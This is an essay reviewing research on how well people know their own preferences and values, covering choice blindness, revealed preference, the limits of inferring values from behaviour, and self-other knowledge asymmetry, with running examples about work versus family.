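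Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, report that participants in the original photograph-swapping study missed 60–80% of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. This effect is known as choice blindness.

Researchers who later compared the wording of explanations after swapped and genuine choices couldn't tell them apart. This raises the worry that ordinary explanations are partly made up too. But a participant who says "I like her smile" may just be describing what is attractive about the photograph in front of her, which she can do for either face. And although missing a swap shows that she has lost track of which face she chose, she may still have known why she chose it at the time.

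Trust also affects whether people notice the swaps. Rebouillat and colleagues describe another study in which participants caught many more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or flustered by a faked computer fault than when she seemed professional and in control. It's reasonable to believe a competent person who tells you what you did a few seconds ago.

Researchers have extended choice blindness to economic decisions, moral judgements and political preferences, which are much closer to values than a choice between strangers' faces is. But Rebouillat and colleagues add that people rarely miss a swap when the choice is familiar to them, as with known brands and political preferences.

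Their own experiment examined when people accept a false account of what they chose. Thirty volunteers watched overlaid, half-transparent images of a face and a spiral and freely decided which to focus on. A computer used brain activity recorded from scalp electrodes to estimate which image had their attention. After five seconds, the screen showed one image as the volunteer's choice, which was deliberately the wrong one in a quarter of the trials. Volunteers then reported what they had really chosen and how confident they were.

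After truthful feedback, 71% of the reports matched the computer's estimate, compared with 57% after false feedback. Confident reports were more accurate than unconfident ones after truthful feedback, as is usual (80% against 58%), but less accurate after false feedback (46% against 66%). The confident errors tended to come from trials on which the brain signal favouring one image had been weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine an inner signal with outside cues, and that when the inner signal is poor they can adopt the outside cue and feel sure of it.

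The drop from 71% to 57% is convincing, because the researchers chose which trials would get false feedback before the experiment began. The reversal of confidence is less certain. In training trials, where the researchers knew what each volunteer was focusing on, the computer was right only about 78% of the time. If it gets a "false feedback" trial wrong, the feedback is accidentally true, and a volunteer who confidently agrees with it is wrongly counted as confabulating. Such errors seem most likely when the signal is weak, but in practice trials the researchers found that the signal was about as strong when the computer was wrong as when it was right. This reduces the concern, though each volunteer did only 20 practice trials. The volunteers also gave no reasons for their choices, so their errors were about what they had chosen, not why.

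### A hundred pairs of homes

The real reasons behind the choices of the shoppers and the people looking at faces are unknown, so nobody could score their explanations in detail. To make such scoring possible, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make a long series of choices. They used these to estimate what had driven the participant's choices, then compared the estimate with what the participant said.

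Participants in the United States made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, which encouraged them to read the table. In one study everybody saw the same pairs of homes, and in another each participant saw a different set. A third study used real films with ratings for plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. After exclusions, each study had between 235 and 251 participants.

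The researchers wanted to recover each person's attribute weights, meaning how strongly each feature of the options moved her choices. The standard model gives a home a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute, multiplies it by a weight between −1 and 1, and adds up the results:

value of a home = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … + weight₉ × score₉

The greater the difference in value between homes A and B, the more likely she is to choose the better one:

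probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (value of A − value of B)))

The number *k* describes how consistent she is. If *k* is zero, she is equally likely to choose either home, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the one with the higher value. A computer can search for the weights that best explain her 100 choices.

People often take shortcuts, though, and the researchers allowed for three of them. A person might use only one attribute, decide which attributes count and weight them equally, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. In an invented example with two attributes, home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and the person's weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen.

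| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sum | 0.415 | 0.405 | A, barely |
| Size only | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.7 | 1.2 | B |
| Only which home is better on each attribute | 0.75 | 0.20 | A, clearly |

The shortcuts, their combinations and the full weighted sum make six possible methods. Only 40% of the participants used the full sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably marked some accurate reports as wrong. To test their procedure, Morris and colleagues simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. The procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the shortcuts correctly for more than 80–90% of the simulated choosers.

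After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a plain description of each shortcut and said how well it described what they had done.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
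| The same, for each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who reported the complete method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the studies of homes, and 15% in the study of films, used a single attribute to choose. Someone who always takes the bigger home can get a nearly perfect score just by saying so, but these people raised the average only a little (second row). Participants also knew more than just which attributes they had ignored (third row). Their reports of the method they used were less impressive, but were still right two to three times as often as guessing, which would be right one time in six.

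Most specialists would have expected a lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the rental homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80 and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The full group also predicted that 36% of participants would report the method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

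### Choosers against paid observers

High accuracy alone doesn't show introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because participants may have inferred their weights from their own choices or from common ideas about what people want in a home. So Morris and colleagues had observers each watch all the choices of one earlier participant, click the same buttons, and answer the same questions about that person. Observers earned more money the more accurate they were, while the original participants had no such incentive.

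The observers still did worse than the choosers. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower. They were also less likely to name the correct method. An observer can therefore be fairly accurate about homes using only behaviour and common sense. Some of the choosers' accuracy may have come from the same sources, but they also had other information to draw on.

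Introspection is the obvious explanation for the choosers' advantage over observers. Another is private knowledge that a person didn't get by introspecting on these particular choices, such as memories of flats she has rented or a settled opinion that she could never live somewhere small. If private knowledge were the explanation, one might expect observers to do better when they were demographically similar to their chooser, and choosers to be more accurate when they had more experience of renting homes or picking films. Morris and colleagues found neither, but these tests are indirect, and the researchers don't claim to have ruled out private knowledge. The question matters less to someone who wants to know her own values than to a theorist, because either way she knows something about her choices that a stranger can't work out from the same record, even when paid.

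The conditions favoured accurate reports, however. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report it. Some may have responded by adopting an explicit rule, such as taking the larger home, and following it a hundred times. Reporting such a rule is much easier than working out why one liked a particular flat. The table also named every attribute that could matter, and the later questions used the same names, whereas few decisions outside a laboratory come with such a list.

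Individual accuracy also varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance, though some of this variation is noise because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. Morris and colleagues tested whether traits such as reasoning ability, attention, and scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight could identify the accurate people, but no trait predicted accuracy reliably. On this evidence, people who consider themselves introspective have no reason to think they are among the accurate ones.

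### Lower scores and noisy choices

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, got lower figures from a similar design. Cash (2023) had called the design "KnoW Me", short for "Knowledge of Weights acquired via Metacognition". (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) Participants made 14 choices among three options with six attributes, then said what percentage of their decision had rested on each attribute. Stated and fitted weights correlated at about 0.54 in the first study of homes. In a second study with homes, jobs, dating profiles and colleges, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51, and for songs it was 0.39. Participants' average confidence in their reports was about 80 out of 100 throughout.

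These correlations are a harder test than those of Morris and colleagues, who correlated the weights *within* each person. There, a participant did well if she knew that size mattered more to her than traffic, even if that is true of nearly everyone. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights *across* people, one attribute at a time. To do well on commuting time, participants had to know whether it mattered more to them than to others.

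The fitted weights were also noisy. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, the correlations reached only 0.59 to 0.65. In the first study, 239 people repeated the task a day or two later. Their stated weights correlated at 0.76 with those from the first session, but the weights fitted to their choices correlated at only 0.47. By the formula given earlier for two noisy measures, even perfect agreement between stated and fitted weights would produce a correlation of only about 0.60 (√(0.76 × 0.47)), so 0.54 is a good result.

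That reading may be too kind. Cash and Oppenheimer think much of the instability comes from people applying their preferences inconsistently, which could itself be a sign that they don't know them well. But another comparison also favours the participants. The weights fitted to a person's choices on the first occasion predicted 83.6% of her choices on the second, and the weights she had stated predicted 81.5%, when guessing would give 33%. Both predictions used the choice data to work out how she ranked the levels of each attribute, so her statements had some help, but they were nearly as good a guide as her earlier choices to how much each attribute would count next time.

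Knowing what drives your choices doesn't mean you know what you will like. In the study of songs, participants chose among three songs from their descriptions and then listened to all three. Excluding participants with tied ratings, only 40% had picked the song they enjoyed most, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among those who had picked wrongly, people with better knowledge of their weights tended to lose less enjoyment, but the correlation was only 0.22.

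*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* reports five experiments with 2,191 people on motives, including prosocial ones (wanting to benefit others). These motives are closer than preferences about kitchens or danceability to the question of whether family comes before career. The experiments compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two correlated strongly, and people reported their motives more accurately than observers inferred them. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed to match.

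They also found that people whose motives didn't meet their own standards tended to misreport how prosocial they were. The woman with the late evenings, who would be ashamed to find that her career came first, is at risk of the same bias.

### What people say they want from an AI system and what they reward

People usually make choices without being given a list of attributes. In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied a case in which people's stated priorities covered only some of the features that might have influenced them. They reanalysed public data from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of various qualities in AI responses, including being factual, creative and safe. Each person then held several conversations with language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same question, and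 the person rated each answer from 1 to 100.

Length, which wasn't mentioned in the survey, had the strongest link to the ratings of any feature of the text. Among answers to the same question, one that was a standard deviation longer got about 5.6 more points, other things being equal. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, and refusals with lower ones.

Participants' stated priorities were almost useless for predicting their judgements on one test and fairly good on another. Chen and colleagues built a text measure for each of seven surveyed qualities. People who rated a quality as more important didn't, on average, show a stronger preference for answers that scored high on its text measure, but they did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong in that quality. The text measures are a likely cause of the poor result. For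 factual and informative content, for example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, and few readers judge an answer that way.

Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, so length may have influenced them through the qualities they cared about. Someone who says she rewards informative answers could then be right that an impression of informativeness guides her, but not notice that length helps create it. But Chen and colleagues only observed these associations. Longer answers may often contain more information, in which case she is making no mistake.

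People could report the influence of length when they had noticed it. Participants whose written comments on earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight later, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But participants' relative priorities among the seven general qualities had no detectable relation to how much length mattered to them.

### How people can know their reasons and still miss an influence

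The model for choosing homes helps reconcile these findings. Its weights describe how much a person cares about each attribute, and its scores describe how good each option seems to her. Morris and colleagues showed that people can report their weights well when the attributes have names and the scores are printed in a table. Outside the laboratory, a person has to form the scores herself, and things she doesn't notice can affect them. The instructor's warmth changed how his accent sounded. Position may have changed how the stockings felt, and length may change how informative an answer seems. In each case, a person could report her weights perfectly and still miss what influenced her scores.

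An unnoticed influence can also tip a close decision. Suppose appearing on the right adds 0.05 to a home's value. In the example with the full weighted sum, A leads by 0.01, so the position of the homes would decide the choice. If A led by 0.30, position would make little difference. The stockings were exactly tied, so even a slight effect of position could decide the choice, whereas Morris and colleagues made sure that the two homes differed substantially on every attribute. They also randomised the order of the homes, excluded choosers who picked the same side more than 80% of the time, and never asked about position. Their participants may have had a slight, unnoticed bias towards one side and still have been right about everything they reported.

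So people seem to know fairly well how much they weighed the considerations they had in mind, but they often seem not to know what shaped their impressions or tipped a close decision. This is an interpretation of separate experiments, and a single experiment could test both claims. Morris and colleagues suggest giving people subtle visual cues known to alter how they choose, then asking whether they can report the change.

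### Reports about family and career

If someone showed the woman a hundred pairs of jobs in a table, with columns for salary, hours and evenings at home, she could probably say quite accurately how much each column had counted. Her actual evenings are different. On perhaps 200 days a year she decides whether to stay another half-hour, and most of those decisions are close. The sight of colleagues still at their desks could tip many of them the same way. Each time, she would explain herself by the deadline or the client, and the explanation would be plausible and perhaps partly true. By the end of the year she would have the diary of someone who puts her career first, even if she cares more about her family. (How far choices can serve as a standard for values at all is a separate problem.)

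Even a perfect report of how much weight a person gives each feature of a home wouldn't show what she cares about for its own sake. She may give size a lot of weight because she wants room for her children, or because she wants to impress the partners at her firm. The participants in these studies reported that size had counted, and the researchers could check only whether it had.

A person's confidence in a report about her own choices is a poor guide to whether it is right. In Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, people were about as sure of how much each feature mattered to them for songs as for homes, although their reports for songs agreed less with their choices. The kind of report is a better guide. A report about a particular recent choice, between options she compared on features she could name, deserves more trust than a general statement such as "family comes first". A report deserves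 less trust if a different answer would embarrass her. She is more likely to be right that the commute mattered more than the kitchen when she chose her house than that she stayed late on Tuesday for the good of the team.

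## Inferring values from choices instead of reports

The researchers who studied rental homes checked people's reports against their choices, but economists have often used choices in place of reports. The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the idea in a 1948 paper on "revealed preference". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we can infer that she prefers the one she bought. Nobody has to ask her what she wants, so it doesn't matter whether she knows herself well or would be ashamed to tell the truth.

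### A donor who contradicts herself

Suppose a donor has 10 tokens to spend on two charities, A and B. The amount of help a token buys at each charity changes between two occasions.

| | Price of A | Price of B | What she buys | Cost | Cost of her other bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 1 | 2 | 2 of A, 4 of B | 10 | 8 |
| Second occasion | 2 | 1 | 4 of A, 2 of B | 10 | 8 |

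On the first occasion she chose 2 of A and 4 of B, though she could have bought 4 of A and 2 of B for 8 tokens and spent the other 2 on one more unit of B. If more help is always better, that larger bundle beats 4 of A and 2 of B, so she must prefer 2 of A and 4 of B to 4 of A and 2 of B. On the second occasion she chose 4 of A and 2 of B, though she could have bought 2 of A and 4 of B for 8 tokens and added a unit of A. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which no consistent ranking allows.

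The rule she has broken is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if she bought it when the other cost no more. The relation also extends along chains, so if she chose X over Y and Y over Z, then X is revealed preferred to Z. GARP says that if X is revealed preferred to Z, she must never buy Z when X would have been cheaper. Anyone who always buys the bundle she ranks highest obeys GARP, provided she always wants more of something. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of choices obeys GARP, some ranking makes each of them the best choice available.

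GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also devised an index of how badly someone fails. It is based on how far all her budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Let *e* be the fraction of each budget that remains. Her choice of one bundle then counts as evidence against the other only if the other cost no more than 10 × *e* tokens. For any *e* above 0.8, this limit is more than the 8 tokens the other bundle costs, and the contradiction remains. At exactly 0.8, the limit equals that cost, so her choices imply only that each bundle is at least as good as the other, which can be true if she is indifferent between them. The index is the largest *e* that removes the contradiction, so hers is 0.8.

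A score of 0.8 therefore means that her budgets would have to shrink by 20% before her choices fitted a single ranking, as if she had wasted up to a fifth of her tokens. It doesn't mean that she knows her values with 80% certainty, or even that she has made a mistake. She gave more to whichever charity was more expensive. If she takes a high price as a sign of careful work, then a unit of A isn't the same thing to her at 2 tokens as at 1, and she hasn't contradicted herself.

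### How consistent people are

To find out how consistent ordinary people are, Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 adults 25 budgets each in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013). The adults came from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. For each budget, participants divided points between two accounts at varying prices. At the end, a computer picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random, and paid out the points in that account. Participants could play safe by balancing the accounts or take a risk by putting more points in the cheaper one.

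The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though those participants faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older participants needed a reduction about 5 percentage points larger than younger ones, and people on low incomes needed one about 3 points larger than people on high incomes. Among households with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the index reflects a general ability to make decisions, though the correlation could have other causes.

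However, a participant could score a perfect 1 for consistency by putting every point into the same account each time, even though she would often be buying the more expensive account when both were equally likely to pay. Twenty-nine participants did almost exactly this. To detect such behaviour, the researchers added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

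Even a sensible and consistent set of choices may not show what a person cares about. Choi and colleagues note that people may follow a simple rule because the problem is complicated, and that their choices may then imply a ranking of the options that differs from their true one. A donor who always splits her tokens equally between two charities could care equally about both, or could be choosing the equal split because she is in a hurry.

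### Noise in paid choices

Choices can correct a self-report only if they measure something more accurately than the report does. The weights fitted to people's choices of homes changed more from one day to the next than the weights people stated, and paid choices about other preferences have a similar problem. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) compared self-ratings with paid choices for six traits. For altruism, participants rated their willingness to share without expecting anything in return, and decided how much of a sum to give to another participant.

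The researchers measured everything twice in a representative sample of 1,950 Americans to estimate how much of the variation in each measure was random error. They then calculated how strongly each self-rating would correlate with the matching choice without that error.

| | Random error in paid choices | Random error in self-ratings | Correlation between the two, corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|
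| Risk tolerance | 25% | 18% | 0.13 |
| Impatience | 16% | 13% | −0.03 |
| Altruism | 44% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Trust | 39% | 18% | 0.17 |
| Reciprocity | 28% | 25% | 0.24 |
| Willingness to punish unfairness | 33% | 33% | 0.19 |

The choices were at least as noisy as the self-ratings for every trait. With this much noise, self-ratings of altruism would correlate with the choices at only about 0.64 (√(0.56 × 0.73)), even if both measured exactly the same thing. The comparison somewhat favors the self-ratings, though, because they used the same question twice, about 20 minutes apart, and people may have remembered their first answer. The two versions of each choice differed in their stakes and other details. Noise also depends on who is choosing, and among students at Caltech, only 14% of the variation in the altruism choice was error.

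The correlations in the last column are already corrected for noise, so noise doesn't explain why they are low. Chapman and colleagues follow economists' convention of treating paid choices as the gold standard, and conclude that self-ratings are poor substitutes. The results do give some reason to doubt the self-ratings. For instance, people's ratings of their own risk tolerance correlated more with how much they gave away (0.19) than with the risks they took (0.13).

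But the ratings and the choices may measure different things. For impatience, people rated whether they put things off when it would be better to do them right away, while the paid choice measured how much money they would need today to give up a later payment. A man who files his taxes at the last minute may still be happy to wait a month for a larger sum. Similarly, someone who gives generously to a hospice may see no reason to give money to a stranger taking the same survey. If she keeps the money in the game, she may still be right to describe herself as generous.

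### Scrolling past midnight

Better measurement would reduce these problems, but choices would still be hard to interpret. Suppose a student scrolls on her phone past midnight most nights and is tired most mornings. Her behavior could mean that she values scrolling more than sleep, or that she values sleep more but fails to act on it.

Watching her in more situations may not settle the question. She goes to bed at eleven when her phone is charging in the kitchen, which suggests that she wants to sleep and that the phone tempts her to stay up. But she may like scrolling best and just not bother to fetch the phone. If we ask her at breakfast to choose that night's bedtime, she says eleven, but at midnight she chooses to stay up.

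Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss this kind of reversal in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Some people would trust the choice she makes at breakfast, because she makes it away from the temptation. Others would trust the choice at midnight, because they think people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and consider it too abstractly in advance. Bernheim and Rangel hold that the pattern of choices alone can't settle the dispute.

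### The same conduct from opposite values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this claim. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer.

They divide the explanation of a person's conduct into two parts. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A planner is whatever turns those values into conduct, including all her skill, bias and weakness of will. The observer sees only the result, which they call the policy:

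planner(reward) = policy

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that he already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. He still can't infer her reward function from it, because for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy. A trivial example is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy regardless.

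In a simplified example, a student goes to bed if her phone is in the kitchen and scrolls if it is in her hand. The table lists three explanations of her behavior.

| What she values | How she chooses | Phone in the kitchen | Phone in her hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep +1, scrolling −1 | Picks the best option, unless the phone is in her hand, when she picks the worst | Sleeps | Scrolls |
| Sleep −1, scrolling +1 | Picks the worst option, unless the phone is in her hand, when she picks the best | Sleeps | Scrolls |
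| +1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the best option | Sleeps | Scrolls |

The first row is the familiar explanation that she wants to sleep but gives in to temptation. The second row reverses both her values and her way of choosing. The two reversals cancel out, so she behaves exactly as in the first row. In the third row, she is perfectly rational and values doing precisely what she does.

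A friend who believes the first explanation should hide her phone, while one who believes the second should leave it on her pillow. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem about a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever he does, there is some possible reward function on which his loss is at least half the largest loss anyone could have caused.

### Why simplicity doesn't decide

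When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might expect this rule to eliminate the second row of the table, which looks contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. A programmer could turn a program for the first explanation into one for the second by adding two instructions, one to reverse the reward and one to reverse the planner. The same two instructions would turn the second back into the first, so neither explanation can be much simpler than the other.

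The third explanation does even better, because it is about as short as an explanation can be. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate everything the student does, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of her conduct. The third explanation is that description plus a few lines that award a point for each action in it.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify when she errs and by how much, and those details can be odd. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would need to include the size of the effect for each good. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, but they don't prove it, because nobody has formally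 defined a reasonable account of a person.

The proof is also limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character, but she would have to know that explanation before designing the language, so the language wouldn't help her infer it.

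Most people would immediately dismiss the second and third explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge each other's wishes and lapses, and often reach the same judgements. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

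The student's own words don't remove the need for such assumptions. She may say at breakfast that she wishes she had slept, but saying so is also behavior, and a perverse enough planner could make her say the opposite of what she values. To use her words as evidence, an observer has to assume that people describing their wishes usually try to tell the truth and have some idea what they want. That assumption is mild, but it requires trusting self-reports, which revealed preference was supposed to make unnecessary.

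### Using only choices made in good conditions

Bernheim and Rangel define what is better for a person directly by what she chooses, and only where her choices agree, instead of trying to discover her underlying objectives. On their definition, one option is unambiguously chosen over another if she never picks the second when the first is available. The student sometimes picks scrolling and sometimes sleep, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other.

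To get more verdicts, they propose discarding choices that people make when they misperceive their options. Suppose a man chooses one option when he hears the alternatives described, and a different one when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should go by the first choice. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, and are hit by cars coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. Evidence that a choice is suspect can come from sources other than choices, such as a test of what the person knew, an eye examination or a brain scan.

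For the student, this means that the midnight choice is suspect if she thinks she has been scrolling for ten minutes and it has been ninety. We could then discard it and go by what she chooses when she can see a clock. But she may know exactly what time it is and how she will feel in the morning, and carry on anyway. On Bernheim and Rangel's definition, a mistake lies in how someone understands her options, so this wouldn't count as one. Their method would keep both choices and give no verdict. (They make an exception for addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards when the user sees cues linked to the drug. To extend this to phones, someone would need similar evidence about phones.)

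They also explain why two natural ways of breaking the tie don't work. Asking the student to choose which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she has to answer before midnight. Her answer is then another choice made at a distance from the temptation, and the question is whether to trust those choices. Counting how often she chooses each way doesn't help either, because the count depends on which occasions we include, and she may think most clearly on a rare occasion.

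### Correcting for known errors

Other economists keep the questionable choices and try to correct for the error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises several such methods. In one, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments contradict each other. The doctor fits a model of how people really choose to those answers, estimating how much the patient exaggerates small probabilities and how much more weight he gives to losses than to gains. The doctor then replaces both estimates with the values an unbiased person would have, and works out what the patient would have chosen.

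This method uses the patient's own answers and changes only what the theory classes as bias. It requires someone to decide which of the patient's preferences are biases. A man who gives extra weight to losing his sight may be misjudging the risk, or he may care more about keeping what he has.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who use such methods assume each person has an "inner rational agent", a flawless reasoner with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the reasoner wants. Removing the distortions is supposed to reveal the person's real preferences. But these economists don't explain how the inner agent reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent.

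In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Already owning the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The students may not even have had a price in mind until someone asked.

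In another of their examples, an ordinary man called Joe is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's tastes along with unlimited information, a perfect memory and complete self-control. They ask whether the cake's position would still affect his choice, and it probably would. If he likes cake and fruit about equally, greater intelligence won't help him choose between them, and the one he notices first may appeal to him more.

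The objection is much weaker when there is a standard outside the person's mind. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake by her own standards. The British road and the student who has lost track of time are similar cases. The student who watches the clock and keeps scrolling is more like Joe, because she isn't mistaken about any fact.

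Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, while structural rationality is usually understood as whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without assuming that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside. This seems a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, since we can hold a person to a standard of consistency without claiming that some part of her already meets it. But the standard doesn't determine how she should become consistent, since a student who values the same mug at $7.12 and $3.12 could fix the conflict by changing either number.

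### What has to be assumed before conduct can correct a report

The woman who says that her family comes first still works until eight. For her evenings to count against what she says, an observer has to assume several things:

- She believed that she could leave at five, and had a roughly correct idea of what it would cost her.
- Her hours at work reflect how much she values her career, and not just how much she needs the salary.
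- In situations like this one, she usually does what she values most.

The first two are ordinary factual claims that someone could test. Her firm could offer her a five o'clock finish with the same pay and prospects, and put the offer in writing so that she doesn't misunderstand it. If she turned it down on several calm occasions, months apart, her conduct would be much stronger evidence than her diary is now. Repeating the offer helps because a single refusal might depend on what happened at work that day.

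The last assumption concerns her planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that her conduct alone can't establish it. An observer could estimate how often she fails to act on her wishes from cases where hardly anyone would dispute what she wants, such as claiming a refund or taking medicine for a painful infection. If she puts off claiming refunds for months, her late evenings may also be partly due to inertia. But he has to assume that she wants the refund and wants the pain to stop, and he believes this mostly because people say they do. So he can use her conduct to overrule her report about her family only if he trusts many other reports, including some of hers.

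## What friends, recordings and predictive models know about a person

The woman's husband has evidence that isn't in her diary. He has seen her check her phone at dinner and heard what she says about colleagues who leave early. Psychologists call people like him informants, and use their ratings of a person alongside the person's own. The woman could use informants' ratings to correct her self-reports if she knew which things about her they judge better than she does.

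### Where other people have the advantage

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) to predict which traits people judge better in themselves and which traits others judge better. It classifies traits by how easy they are to observe and how desirable or undesirable they are. People should judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because they can feel their own nervousness and hide it from others. Others should judge better on very flattering or unflattering traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge their own objectively. People should therefore have the clearest advantage in judging themselves on traits that are hard to observe and neither flattering nor unflattering.

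Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) adds that people who know us well are also better placed to judge our visible behaviour. The textbook chapter *ACCURATE SELF-KNOWLEDGE* (W. W. Norton) gives a plausible reason. Whether someone is short-tempered depends on how she compares with others. A traveller who meets a rude airline clerk observes only her own reaction, which seems to her the natural one. Someone further back in the queue can watch one passenger shrug and the next shout at the same clerk.

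Vazire tested the model on 165 volunteers, who rated their own personalities. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each volunteer. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes how she checked the ratings against measures that didn't come from any of the raters. The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion, where the researchers watched who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in front of stern-looking experimenters. Coders searched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

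People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Friends had no advantage in judging talkativeness and assertiveness, and even strangers identified extraverts about as well as anyone. So the test supported the model's claims about hidden and flattering traits, but not the idea that friends are better judges of visible behaviour.

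The friends' ratings were more accurate than the volunteers' own, even though they were often more flattering. Suppose three students have IQs of 100, 110 and 120, and their friends guess 120, 130 and 140. Each guess is 20 points too high, but the guesses put the students in the right order, which is what a correlation measures. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that self-ratings on such traits had almost no relation to reality, because some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves.

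This model gives no clear prediction about values. How much the woman cares about her family is hard to observe, which favours her own judgement, but it is also flattering or shameful, which favours her husband's, and the model doesn't specify which matters more. Vazire's essay lists fears, hopes and preferences among the things people typically know best about themselves. That may be right, but her test didn't include any of them.

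### A later test on abilities

Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues tested the model on six abilities among 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18 (*The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, 2018). The pupils took a test of each ability and rated themselves on it, and two randomly chosen classmates also rated them. The table gives the correlations between ratings and test scores.

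| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Numerical | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Spatial | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

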